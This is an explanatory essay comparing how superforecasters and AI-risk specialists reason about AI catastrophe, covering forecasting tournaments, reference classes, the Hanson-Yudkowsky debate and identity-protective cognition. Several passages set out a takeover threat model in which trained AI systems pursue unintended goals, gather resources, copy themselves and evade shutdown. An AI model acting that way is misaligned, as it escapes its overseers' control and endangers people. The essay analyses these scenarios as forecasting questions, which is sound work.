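# Outside-view forecasters and inside-view specialists on AI: is method a matter of identity?

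## The two groups and their two kinds of evidence

Estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe vary enormously, and much of the variation is between two groups of forecasters. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. AI specialists, whom the studies call "domain experts", work on AI or its risks. Superforecasters tend to start with how often similar things have happened before, and they usually give a low probability of an AI catastrophe this century. The specialists who worry about AI tend to start with how the systems work, and their estimates are many times higher.

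The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, has twice had the two groups debate AI risk. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters. One aim, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, was to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and FRI paid participants for persuading others. In April and May 2023 it had 22 people spend eight weeks on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that these participants could summarise the other side's arguments well. Neither side changed its views much in either project.

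Each group may be right to distrust the other's kind of evidence. Or each group's way of judging evidence may have become part of its members' identity, so that they discount the other kind.

### Who counts as a member

The idea of a superforecaster comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who in the 1980s began collecting checkable predictions from experts on politics and economics. He published the results in 2005. The experts had done barely better than random guessing, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, which Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won.

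The questions covered topics such as the price of Brent crude, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the organisers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the score penalises confident mistakes heavily. Superforecasters were the people who consistently scored best. Karvetski (2021) reports in *Superforecasters*, a white paper from the company Good Judgment, that they routinely placed in the top 2% for accuracy, though the company has an obvious interest in the figure.

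Their skill on questions of this sort is well attested. Whether it carries over to the year 2100 is another matter. In the company's own comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and Rosenberg and colleagues say flatly that there is no evidence that anyone forecasts technological change well over long horizons. (Tetlock is one of the authors, so this is not a complaint from the other camp.)

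The specialists are a less clearly defined group. The 2022 tournament covered nuclear, biological and other risks as well as AI, and its experts included well-published AI researchers at leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank generalists who study existential risk. For the "concerned" group in its 2023 project, FRI instead sought people who would put the risk above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the work. The group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The opposing "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

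So the results about "the experts" in these studies don't describe people who build AI in general. Within that wider group, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas worried least. Knowing little about AI safety may make people complacent, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study it. Either way, the dispute with the superforecasters involves one part of the AI profession far more than the rest.

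### The outside view and the inside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the two views with Amos Tversky, drew the distinction from a failure of his own. He and Dan Lovallo described it in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage.

In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year's work, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to have a complete draft ready for the Ministry of Education. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a team member who was an expert in curriculum development how long other teams had needed, from the same stage, to create a curriculum where none existed. The expert said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he could think of none among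 the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked whether anything made the present team better than those, the expert said no, he thought it was slightly below average.

The team carried on regardless and finished some eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook. (The 1993 text turns the 40% into "an even chance of failure" a few lines further on. Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, a later retelling, sticks to 40%.)

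The team's notes came from the *inside view*, which means forecasting a case from its own details and the causes at work in it. The members extrapolated from the number of chapters they had planned and the time the first two had taken. They could not have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would delay them for years. The expert's answer about other teams came from the *outside view*, which means forecasting a case from how often similar cases had each outcome. The set of past cases, here the earlier curriculum teams, is the *reference class*. The *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, which was 40% for giving up.

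The story is about neglected evidence as well as optimism. The expert already knew the history of the other teams, but he had never connected it with the project in front of him, and his own first estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The 1993 paper describes this as a general weakness of decision makers, who tend to regard their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

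For Kahneman, the base rate is a starting point, the prediction one would make about a case knowing only its category. The particulars of the case then adjust it. Someone guessing the height of a woman from New York should start from the average for women in the city, and guess higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. Kahneman also warned against reading too much into the eight years. He wrote that the outside view's accuracy in this one instance was "surely a fluke", and the case for the method has to rest on the general ground that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

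Choosing a reference class is easy for a curriculum but hard for advanced AI. Participants in the 2023 project brought up the Industrial Revolution, the panic over the Y2K computer bug, and the extinction of other species after humans arrived. These comparisons lead to very different estimates, and Kahneman's advice includes no rule for choosing among them.

Many people fall back on a more general *status-quo prior*. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering new evidence, and a status-quo prior is the expectation that things will stay as they are or change slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics were somewhat anchored on this assumption. It is natural for superforecasters because they rely on the record of the past, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* includes the outside view in its list of practices.

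The concerned specialists rely mainly on *mechanistic arguments*, which infer an outcome from how a system works, in this case from how developers train AI systems and how those systems behave. This is inside-view reasoning, but more ambitious than the curriculum team's. The team estimated that the rest of its work would take two years by extrapolating from the time two chapters had taken. To make a mechanistic argument, the specialists have to identify the causes and explain why they would produce the predicted outcome.

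### One argument of each kind

The mechanistic case for alarm, pieced together from what the concerned participants wrote in 2023, is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems far more capable than people. They train a system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, and nobody writes its goals into it line by line. A system that behaves well in training may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training, and may pursue something else in situations that training never covered. Whatever the goal is, gaining resources and avoiding being switched off will help to achieve it. Specialists call this tendency *instrumental convergence*. A system with such a goal that is much more capable than people could take over the energy, land and materials that people live on. It would not need to be hostile, just as hostility does not explain why humans rather than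 other mammals have shaped most of the planet's surface. Competition gives every company a reason to press ahead before anyone knows how to prevent this.

The argument depends on its steps rather than on a count of past cases, and a critic can attack any of them. For instance, some skeptics expected systems trained on human data to pick up human values, which would remove most of the danger if true. *Why They Disagree* (2025) finds that opposing positions on existential risk diverge mainly over causal claims like this one. Beneath these it finds a disagreement over whether AI is an artifact that its makers can anticipate and control or a process whose failures people cannot foresee.

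The base-rate case for calm starts with the fact that humanity has survived hundreds of thousands of years of plagues, wars and new technologies. Many inventions that people predicted would transform or ruin society turned out not to matter much. Even the important ones spread slowly, which left time to notice the dangers and respond. A forecaster who knew only this would assign a very low probability to new technology causing human extinction within a given lifetime.

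The same case has a second reference class, made up of arguments instead of events. A member of the concerned group, under the alias Stella, stated it most clearly in a summary of the skeptics' views that the organisers had requested. According to this summary, the arguments for existential risk from AI involve long lines of reasoning about vague concepts such as "intelligence", without direct empirical evidence at each step. Arguments of that type are often wrong, so a listener who cannot find the faulty step should still expect that there is one.

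Outside-view forecasters judge a mechanistic argument by the track record of similar arguments, without examining the argument itself. This method is powerful, but it infuriates specialists who have spent years on the details and see it as a refusal to engage. They answer that no earlier technology could outthink the people who made it, so the track record doesn't apply to AI. To a superforecaster, that sounds like the curriculum team explaining why the other teams don't count.

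### Evidence in odds

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how far an argument or a finding ought to move someone. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true against the probability that it is false, so that 20% becomes 1 to 4. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

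The prior odds are the odds of a claim before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, described how one finding would change the views of the 2023 skeptics. If METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body found that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off, the skeptics would raise their probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 from 0.1% to about 1%. Their odds would go from 1:999 to 1:99, which gives a likelihood ratio of 999 ÷ 99, or about 10. The skeptics gave the finding only about a 1% chance.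 Together, these estimates imply that they saw roughly a 10% chance of the finding in a world on course for catastrophe and a 1% chance otherwise.

Someone who starts at 25%, as the median concerned participant did, has odds of 1 to 3. Evidence with the same likelihood ratio of 10 raises those odds to 10 to 3, or about 77%. The two people have learned the same fact and agree on its likelihood ratio, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 25 percentage points to 76.

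Participants disagreed about how much a positive finding should change a forecast. One concerned participant, "Riley", would have raised their risk estimate from 30% to only 35%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The skeptics' ratio was eight times as large. Some of the concerned forecasters thought the finding would lower the risk, because it would provoke governments into acting or show that the testing worked.

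Discounting a piece of evidence completely means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose a superforecaster believes that clever people would produce a persuasive theory of AI doom whether or not doom was coming. For that forecaster, the theory has a ratio near 1, however well made it is. A specialist may likewise think that humanity would have survived until now whether or not advanced AI is going to be lethal, so the long record of survival also has a ratio near 1. Both judgments are defensible, but they are also convenient for anyone who doesn't want to change their mind, and the arithmetic is the same whether a person chose the ratio honestly or for convenience.

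### Identity or merit

Since people with different priors can disagree indefinitely without making a mistake, a stubborn disagreement proves little on its own. Still, the lack of movement in participants' forecasts in 2022 troubled the organisers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling after four months of discussion if the participants had been Bayesians sifting clues methodically. They find it less puzzling if people were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, with little risk of embarrassment over forecasts about 2100, which nobody expects to see scored.

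Identity is one possible explanation for why people look for confirmation. On this account, each group has a methodological identity, meaning that its members define themselves partly by how they judge evidence. Superforecasters see themselves as people who take base rates seriously, and safety researchers as people who follow an argument about AI even to an alarming conclusion. Yielding to the other group's kind of evidence would lower their standing in their own eyes and their colleagues', so they give that evidence less weight than it merits.

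The rival explanation is that each group is right to discount the other's evidence. Theories with many untested steps have a poor record, and base rates provide little information about events without precedent. People who see one of these weaknesses clearly will not change their minds after eight weeks of courteous argument, and they should not, because such argument supplies very little new evidence about what AI will do.

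These accounts predict different things. If merit alone explains the discount, it should shrink as the evidence improves, for example when someone demonstrates a previously theoretical danger in a real system. The skeptics of 2023 said such demonstrations would shift their views. If identity explains much of the discount, it should persist after the reasons for it have weakened, and should depend more on a person's group than on the quality of the evidence.

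Both explanations can be partly true, even of the same person. Someone can learn a method from colleagues, keep using it partly because those colleagues would notice if they stopped, and be right to use it. The mixture may differ between the two groups. After watching the groups argue for two months, Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that they did not know why each side defaulted to its own way of reasoning, and suggested some combination of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives. Training is the hardest of these to assign to either explanation, because people learn from it both which evidence is good and what sort of person relies on that evidence.

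## How far the outside view and the inside view are opposites

The outside view and the inside view overlap more than the people who use the labels usually admit. If every forecast mixes base rates with reasoning about causes, then "outside-view forecaster" may just be a name for someone who finds AI less alarming than an "inside-view specialist" does. Identity could not then explain why each group is loyal to its own method, because both would be using the same one.

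### Choosing a reference class

Any case belongs to many classes. A fifty-year-old man may also be a smoker and a marathon runner, and these groups die at different rates. The question of which rate to use for him is the *reference class problem*. An insurer could narrow the class to fifty-year-old smokers who run marathons. Its members would resemble him more, but there would be fewer of them. If the insurer kept adding details, the class would eventually contain only him, with no deaths from which to estimate a rate.

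The insurer has to stop adding details to the man's description at some point, and the right point depends on what shortens people's lives. Including whether he smokes but not his surname is a judgement about causes. The insurer can test that judgement against records of a million lives, but a forecaster with only a handful of cases can't, so the accuracy of the forecast depends on the judgement.

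Even in Kahneman's curriculum example, a model case of the outside view, the team relied on a small inside-view judgement of this sort without noticing. The expert compared the team with other groups writing new curricula, rather than with projects that psychologists had run or that Israelis had started in 1976. Nobody argued about the reference class because everyone could see that the same things delay most curriculum teams.

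The dispute over AI is mostly about how to judge causes. AI is a new technology, a subject of apocalyptic predictions and possibly a more intelligent newcomer to the planet, and counting cases within any of these classes doesn't show which description matters.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about the outside and inside views for years before anyone ran a forecasting tournament on AI risk. Their argument began on a mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar ones took.

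Yudkowsky (2005) replied in the same thread that AI had no similar cases. He argued that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, which roughly means repeated draws from one unchanging source. Analogies don't meet that standard, he said, and people tend to pick them after deciding on the answer.

Hanson offered a class anyway. It consisted of all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it, and one could count how often the event then happened. This was a clever move, because it turned the claim to be unique into the condition of membership. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what the count would show. Why not, he asked, take predictions by people whose name ends in N? (Robin Hanson's does.)

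Hanson answered that Kahneman and Lovallo had not set such a strict standard, and pointed to their warning about treating every problem as unique. He thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually improve on it, much as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition. His reply is fair for problems on which somebody has compared the two views, but neither man had such a comparison for radically new technology.

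Hanson and Yudkowsky debated mainly on a blog in late 2008 and later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. They disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI might go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%.

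Hanson's argument started from the long history of growth, in which he saw a few sudden shifts to a faster pace. These came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. By his figures, brain size once doubled every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. If the pattern held, the next shift would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But farming and industry had not let one small group take over everything, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily to competitors. He therefore expected the next shift to spread through the economy too.

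Hanson's argument is an outside view, but his reference class points to an economy that doubles within weeks. In 2023, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median skeptic gave only a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. An expectation of slow change therefore has to come from something other than the decision to use reference classes.

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for ordinary projects, where the same causes produce the delays each time and people are reliably too optimistic. He also thought a detailed inside view could work when people understand every part precisely, as engineers did when they plotted the path of the first moon rocket. For something with new causes, he proposed a *weak inside view*, in which the forecaster reasons about the causes but draws only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one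 side.

His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend throughout. If minds that think a million times faster replaced them, progress should speed up, and the trend's past steadiness is no evidence to the contrary. This reasoning is hard to fault, but it shows only that progress would speed up. Concluding that one machine would take over requires further steps, and Hanson kept asking for them.

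Hanson also rejected the contrast between surface analogies and deep causes. He argued that every comparison ignores some details, and that which details matter depends on its purpose. A hammer and a mask of similar colour and texture are alike to someone decorating a wall but not to someone packing a toolkit. Hanson took his categories from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades, while Yudkowsky had largely devised his himself.

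Yudkowsky replied that the grouping assumed the conclusion. He wrote that to use one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI "is very nearly to finish your thesis right ...". He wanted to know where the category came from. Hanson had said that a hammer's volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry. But imagining how to pack a thin ten-foot pin, which is causal reasoning, shows that shape matters too.

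When pressed, Hanson defended his choice of reference class by appealing to a causal mechanism. He wrote that in Yudkowsky's scenario, a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends on its knowledge starts to grow faster because a feedback channel has widened, and that growth economists had studied such systems. So Yudkowsky was right that the choice of class rests on a view about causes, but it doesn't follow that his own view was better.

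He also needed past cases. He pointed out that we can predict Socrates' death from hemlock either from the deaths of other people who drank it or from what one of its chemicals does where nerves meet muscles. The second method would work even for the first person ever to drink hemlock. But it still relies on a generalisation from past cases, that these molecules will behave as countless others have.

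Both men knew their arguments were weakly supported. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky wondered how well causal reasoning had done in the past when it conflicted with a trend, and had trouble thinking of a single example. That is an outside-view question about the inside view, and nobody had the data to answer it. The two men discussed hand-written code and software copies of human brains as routes to machine intelligence, but developers took neither and instead built today's systems, which learn from data.

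### "Outside view!" as a way to end an argument

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). A LessWrong user, taw, had put belief in an AI-driven "Singularity" in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, whose success rate was supposedly 0%. Hanson had used past shifts in growth as his class. Yudkowsky called this game "reference class tennis" and said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the appearance of human design alongside evolution. Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it resembled their class.

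Yudkowsky's main complaint was about using the outside view to stop considering arguments. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. A forecaster who relies on the students' past finishing times and ignores their new plans will do well. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The evidence supports ignoring further arguments when the new case is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. Self-improving AI is not that similar to past cases, so results about homework don't justify disregarding arguments about how such an AI would behave.

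Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent far longer than most people on those arguments. He also said that the two views were ends of a continuum. Outside views use more visible features whose value is widely known, while inside views use more hidden ones and longer chains of inference. To him, what mattered was how well grounded the features were. Another commenter distinguished refusing to hear an argument from predicting that it will turn out to be weak. Someone who predicts this expects the argument to have a likelihood ratio near 1, but can still listen and be surprised.

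A character in Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, makes a better objection, which is that a poor outside view may still be the best estimate available. Someone who has only watched people sleep can guess that a cat will sleep for eight hours, though with less confidence than for another person. Cats actually sleep much longer. A distant reference class should give way to a causal argument only if that argument is better, and whether it was better was the point in dispute.

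### One label for many practices

By 2021 people were using the two labels so loosely that Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wanted people to stop using them. He had once urged others to use the outside view far more. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he listed what he remembered people calling the outside view in hundreds of conversations. The list included forecasting from a reference class, but also extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a large group, correcting for a suspected bias and feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. His list for the inside view ranged from detailed causal models to trusting a few admired people. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines was on both lists.

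Kokotajlo argued that the outside view got its good reputation from research on reference classes, but that people now mostly use the term for other practices, so those practices get credit they haven't earned. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Someone who says that AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset or a hunch, and the listener can't tell which. He thought every practice on both lists had its uses, and asked people to name the one they meant.

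A critical reviewer of the post answered that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes dropping those words, and that it would be enough to ask people what they mean. Another commenter saw a common thread in each list, with the outside practices based on patterns and the inside ones on mechanisms, and found the labels useful for tracking what an argument is meant to do. Kokotajlo replied to the reviewer that he had never denied that there was some common thread, but he doubted that it helped anyone judge how far to trust a given forecast.

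That reply seems right, and it complicates the identity explanation. Two people who both favour "the outside view" may share little beyond the phrase. People can certainly be loyal to a phrase, but that loyalty doesn't show that they weigh evidence in the same way.

### How the 2023 participants argued

In the transcripts and forum posts that Rosenberg and colleagues printed, both sides make outside-view and inside-view arguments. The concerned group had its own reference class, which was less intelligent species after humans arrived. Large mammals disappeared from most continents, and "Wesley", a concerned participant, cited the other human species that vanished when *Homo sapiens* emerged. One member of the group made an outside-view revision, lowering their estimate of AI risk after learning more about how often other species had died out.

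The extinctions in this reference class are weaker evidence than they look because humans caused all of them, so they give only one example of what a much more intelligent newcomer does. Choosing different species can also support the opposite conclusion. "Blake", a skeptic, asked who in their right mind would hunt down every last cockroach on Earth. Counting extinctions can't settle whether people facing advanced AI would be more like mammoths or cockroaches, because that depends on what the AI would want and what would stand in its way.

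The skeptics also made many mechanistic arguments. "Dean" argued that deceiving people uses up an AI system's resources and makes its behaviour more complex, so a deceptive system would probably perform worse than an honest one. "Ash" similarly argued that violence is risky and takes a lot of resources, and that predators choose their attacks with care. Another mechanistic argument was that AI will pick up human values from its training data. One anonymous skeptic, who assumed that AI would eventually take power, added that developers would build each system on earlier ones.

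The most technical of these arguments came from "Eve", another skeptic, who quoted an essay by Andrei Plakhov of the Russian technology company Yandex. The essay discusses a thought experiment in which an AI ordered to make as many paper clips as possible destroys humanity for the raw material. Plakhov answered that engineers don't set goals like that. They use *regularisation*, which builds a preference for small and simple solutions into the goal. A system that has to make a lot of clips soon and cheaply gains nothing by seizing the planet. Wesley replied with a mathematical paper on power-seeking whose results also cover systems with limited goals. Eve answered that the paper might explain cheating and shortcuts, but not the end of the world. Apart from Wesley's aside about *Homo sapiens*, neither appealed to a base rate.

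The skeptic "Kim" used both kinds of argument in a single post on how fast AI could improve itself. Kim began with a reference class of books, trucks, computer chips and better harvests, which all helped people make more of the same without setting off an explosion. Kim then argued from a mechanism, saying that a shortage of intelligence can't be holding AI companies back because they could already hire many more clever people and choose not to. "Xander", from the concerned group, replied that the cases weren't alike and drew on Hanson's work on the economics of digital minds, in which output might double as often as every few weeks. Dean pointed to the years it takes to build data centres.

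These exchanges show that some superforecasters reason about how AI works and that some specialists consider the past. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often each side used each kind of argument.

### Default success and default failure

"Teshi", a concerned participant, described a difference more basic than the choice of evidence. Skeptics tend to list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities. Teshi called this *default-success* reasoning, because humanity survives unless everything on the list happens. Teshi and many others in the concerned group instead use *default-failure* reasoning, in which they list everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities.

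If a catastrophe requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If safety instead requires five such steps, the chance of safety is about 3%, so the risk is about 97%. Someone who is completely unsure about every step can arrive at either figure.

The two lists can't both be complete, because the probabilities of catastrophe and safety would then add up to 100%, and here they add up to about 6%. In the other 94% of futures, some things go wrong and some go right, and neither list happens in full. The forecast depends almost entirely on the default, because a default-success forecaster counts all of these futures as survival and a default-failure forecaster counts them all as catastrophe.

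Real steps are also rarely independent. Developers who miss a dangerous goal during training may be more likely to miss the signs of it later. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have occurred. If the first step stays at 50% and the other four rise to 80%, the result is 20% instead of 3%. With all five at 80%, it is 33%. Good outcomes can also cluster, since a company careful enough to take one precaution will probably take the next.

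| Probability of each of five steps, given the earlier ones | Risk if catastrophe needs all five | Risk if safety needs all five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 23% |

Dependence narrows the gap between the two frames' estimates, and at high enough probabilities the frame that gave the lower estimate gives the higher one. But dependence isn't a basis for choosing which frame to use.

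Critics of default-success estimates also object that splitting a claim into many steps biases the result downward. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. People are reluctant to assign 99% to any claim about the future, so each extra step lowers the total whether or not there is a real reason to doubt it. Someone who thinks a claim is 80% likely and divides it into five steps should give each about 96%. If they give each step 80% instead, their estimate falls to 33% even though they have learned nothing new. A list of steps also usually describes only one way to reach an outcome, and there may be others.

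The objection applies equally to a long list of requirements for safety, where the same bias makes survival look too unlikely. The number of steps is also partly a matter of taste. Wesley thought the case for extinction was short: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. A skeptic would say each of those clauses contains several steps. "Pascal", another of the concerned, said one of the skeptics' best arguments was that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability.

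### Which argument gives way

The remaining difference in method is easiest to see in a recorded call between Wesley and Blake. Wesley compared humanity to a driver whose accelerator has jammed while the engine keeps getting more powerful. A passenger who notes that the car hasn't crashed so far is reasoning from a record set at lower speeds. Blake accepted that the car might crash, but found it implausible that it would crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1, since a century is a tiny part of the time in which humanity could die out.

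Each then conceded much of the other's case. Wesley said it would take something really extraordinary to knock humanity off course. Blake said that present safeguards didn't look sufficient, that people might not invent better ones in time, and that this might seem inconsistent with a forecast of one in a thousand. The moderator suggested this was because Blake gave most of the probability to the countless possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake thought that might be fair. Wesley couldn't see why humans would turn out fine in 99% of those.

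Blake and Wesley shared many premises but disagreed about which should take priority. Blake started from humanity's record and thought that it, together with the general unpredictability of the world, outweighed a worrying argument about causes. Wesley thought the argument about causes outweighed the record, because AI would remove the conditions that had produced that record.

The answers to one of the project's forecasting questions show the same contrast. The question was about a theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Such a solution would have cut the median concerned forecaster's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate. Both groups gave it a 5% chance of appearing by 2030. Experts chosen by the concerned side would have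 judged the solution, so the figures partly reflect trust in those experts. They are still consistent with the skeptics being willing to change their minds because of demonstrations rather than theory.

A rule about which argument to favor when two conflict is much less than a complete method, but people can be loyal to it. The rule matters most when a long record and a plausible mechanism support opposite conclusions, and whether AI will end human history is one of the clearest examples.

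## What it means for a method to be part of who someone is

If a method is part of how people define themselves, they lose something besides accuracy when they give it up. The identity explanation therefore requires more than a consistent preference, since someone can prefer base rates to arguments about causes in every forecast they make without being attached to base rates.

### Four marks

A *methodological identity* has four features. People who have one describe themselves by their method, as people who "think in base rates" or "reason from first principles". Their group gives them standing for using it, through praise, invitations or jobs, and they lose standing if they depart from it. They also discount evidence from the other method before examining it.

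Self-description is the easiest of these to observe and probably the least informative, since calling oneself rigorous costs nothing. Loss of standing is more telling, particularly when the departure turned out well. A group that only thinks less of members whose forecasts fail is rewarding accuracy, and the method is just a means to it. A group that also thinks less of a member who got the right answer in the wrong way values the method for its own sake. (It may have a decent reason, because bad methods sometimes get lucky.)

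Discounting evidence in advance can also be sensible. A patent examiner who has read forty designs for perpetual motion machines doesn't need an open mind about the forty-first. But a reader who expected a flaw, looked hard and found none has learned something, and their discount should shrink at least a little. A discount that never shrinks, or that grows when colleagues are watching, is better evidence of identity.

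Several other things can produce the same behaviour. A football scout might judge young players by watching them and ignore the statistics his club has bought. He may do it from *habit*, in which case a week with the statistics would probably change him. It may be a matter of *skill*, if he is good at watching players and bad with numbers but believes the colleague who understands them. He may have a different *prior*, having seen many youth-league statistics that meant nothing, and a run of good signings based on the numbers would change his mind. He may have a *financial interest*, because a club with good statistics needs fewer scouts, and he would object less if his job were guaranteed. Or he may be loyal to a *conclusion*, because he wants the club to sign a particular boy, and he will quote the statistics as soon as they support signing him.

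Now suppose his job is safe, he has had the training, he has seen the statistics work and he has no favourite. If he still won't use the statistics, because he sees himself as a man who can spot a player and the other scouts would laugh at him, his method is part of his identity.

People's motives are usually mixed, and an identity may well begin as a skill that others admired. When someone seems to discount evidence because of their identity, a different prior is the hardest other explanation to rule out, because it would give them a good reason to discount the evidence just as much. Most psychological research on loyalty and evidence has run into this difficulty.

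### Identity-protective cognition

The best-known theory of how group loyalty affects judgement is about politics. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) describe *identity-protective cognition*, in which people interpret evidence so that they can go on agreeing with their group. People tend to do this when a position on a factual question has become a sign of membership, because they depend on their groups both emotionally and materially.

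Holding to a group's opinion can be rational for the individual. One voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a voter who disagrees with their group may lose friends or work. People who make forecasts about 2100 face similar incentives, because colleagues can read their forecasts long before anyone can score them.

To test the theory, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a test of *numeracy*, meaning skill with numbers and the inclination to use it. Each person then had to interpret a small table of results from a made-up study. For some, the table showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a skin cream. For others, the same numbers showed in how many cities crime fell or rose with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. By swapping the column headings, the researchers could make the numbers support either answer.

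The table was designed to be easy to misread. Suppose, with simpler numbers than the original, that 200 people who used the cream got better and 100 got worse, while 80 who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Only two-thirds of the users improved, compared with four-fifths of the non-users. The cream can still seem to work, because most users improved and more users than non-users improved. Across all versions, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer.

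In the skin cream versions, numeracy helped and politics made no difference. About three-quarters of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. In the handgun versions, only 57% of that tenth did, and their success depended on whether the answer suited their politics. In the researchers' statistical model, partisans were more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics than when it didn't, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate.

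Kahan and colleagues explain this by suggesting that anyone who likes the conclusion of the quick, wrong reading accepts it, and that numerate people compare the proportions only when that reading goes against their side. If this is right, intelligence and training do not protect people from this bias, which would matter for two groups as clever as superforecasters and AI safety researchers.

### Loyalty or expectation?

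A result that Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted suggests that people's expectations, as well as their loyalties, can affect how carefully they read a table. With politics and numeracy held at their averages, participants were about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that crime had risen after a ban. The researchers thought that many people across the political range may have expected a ban not to work.

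In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) turned this into a general objection to two common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same methods but vary whether the result is politically welcome. In the other, they present the same information but vary whether it is attached to a friendly or hostile party. Tappin and colleagues argue that both manipulations change other things along with political motivation, so the experimenter can't tell which of them affected people's reasoning. For example, people usually expect the results they welcome, and even a reader with no political loyalties will check a surprising result more carefully.

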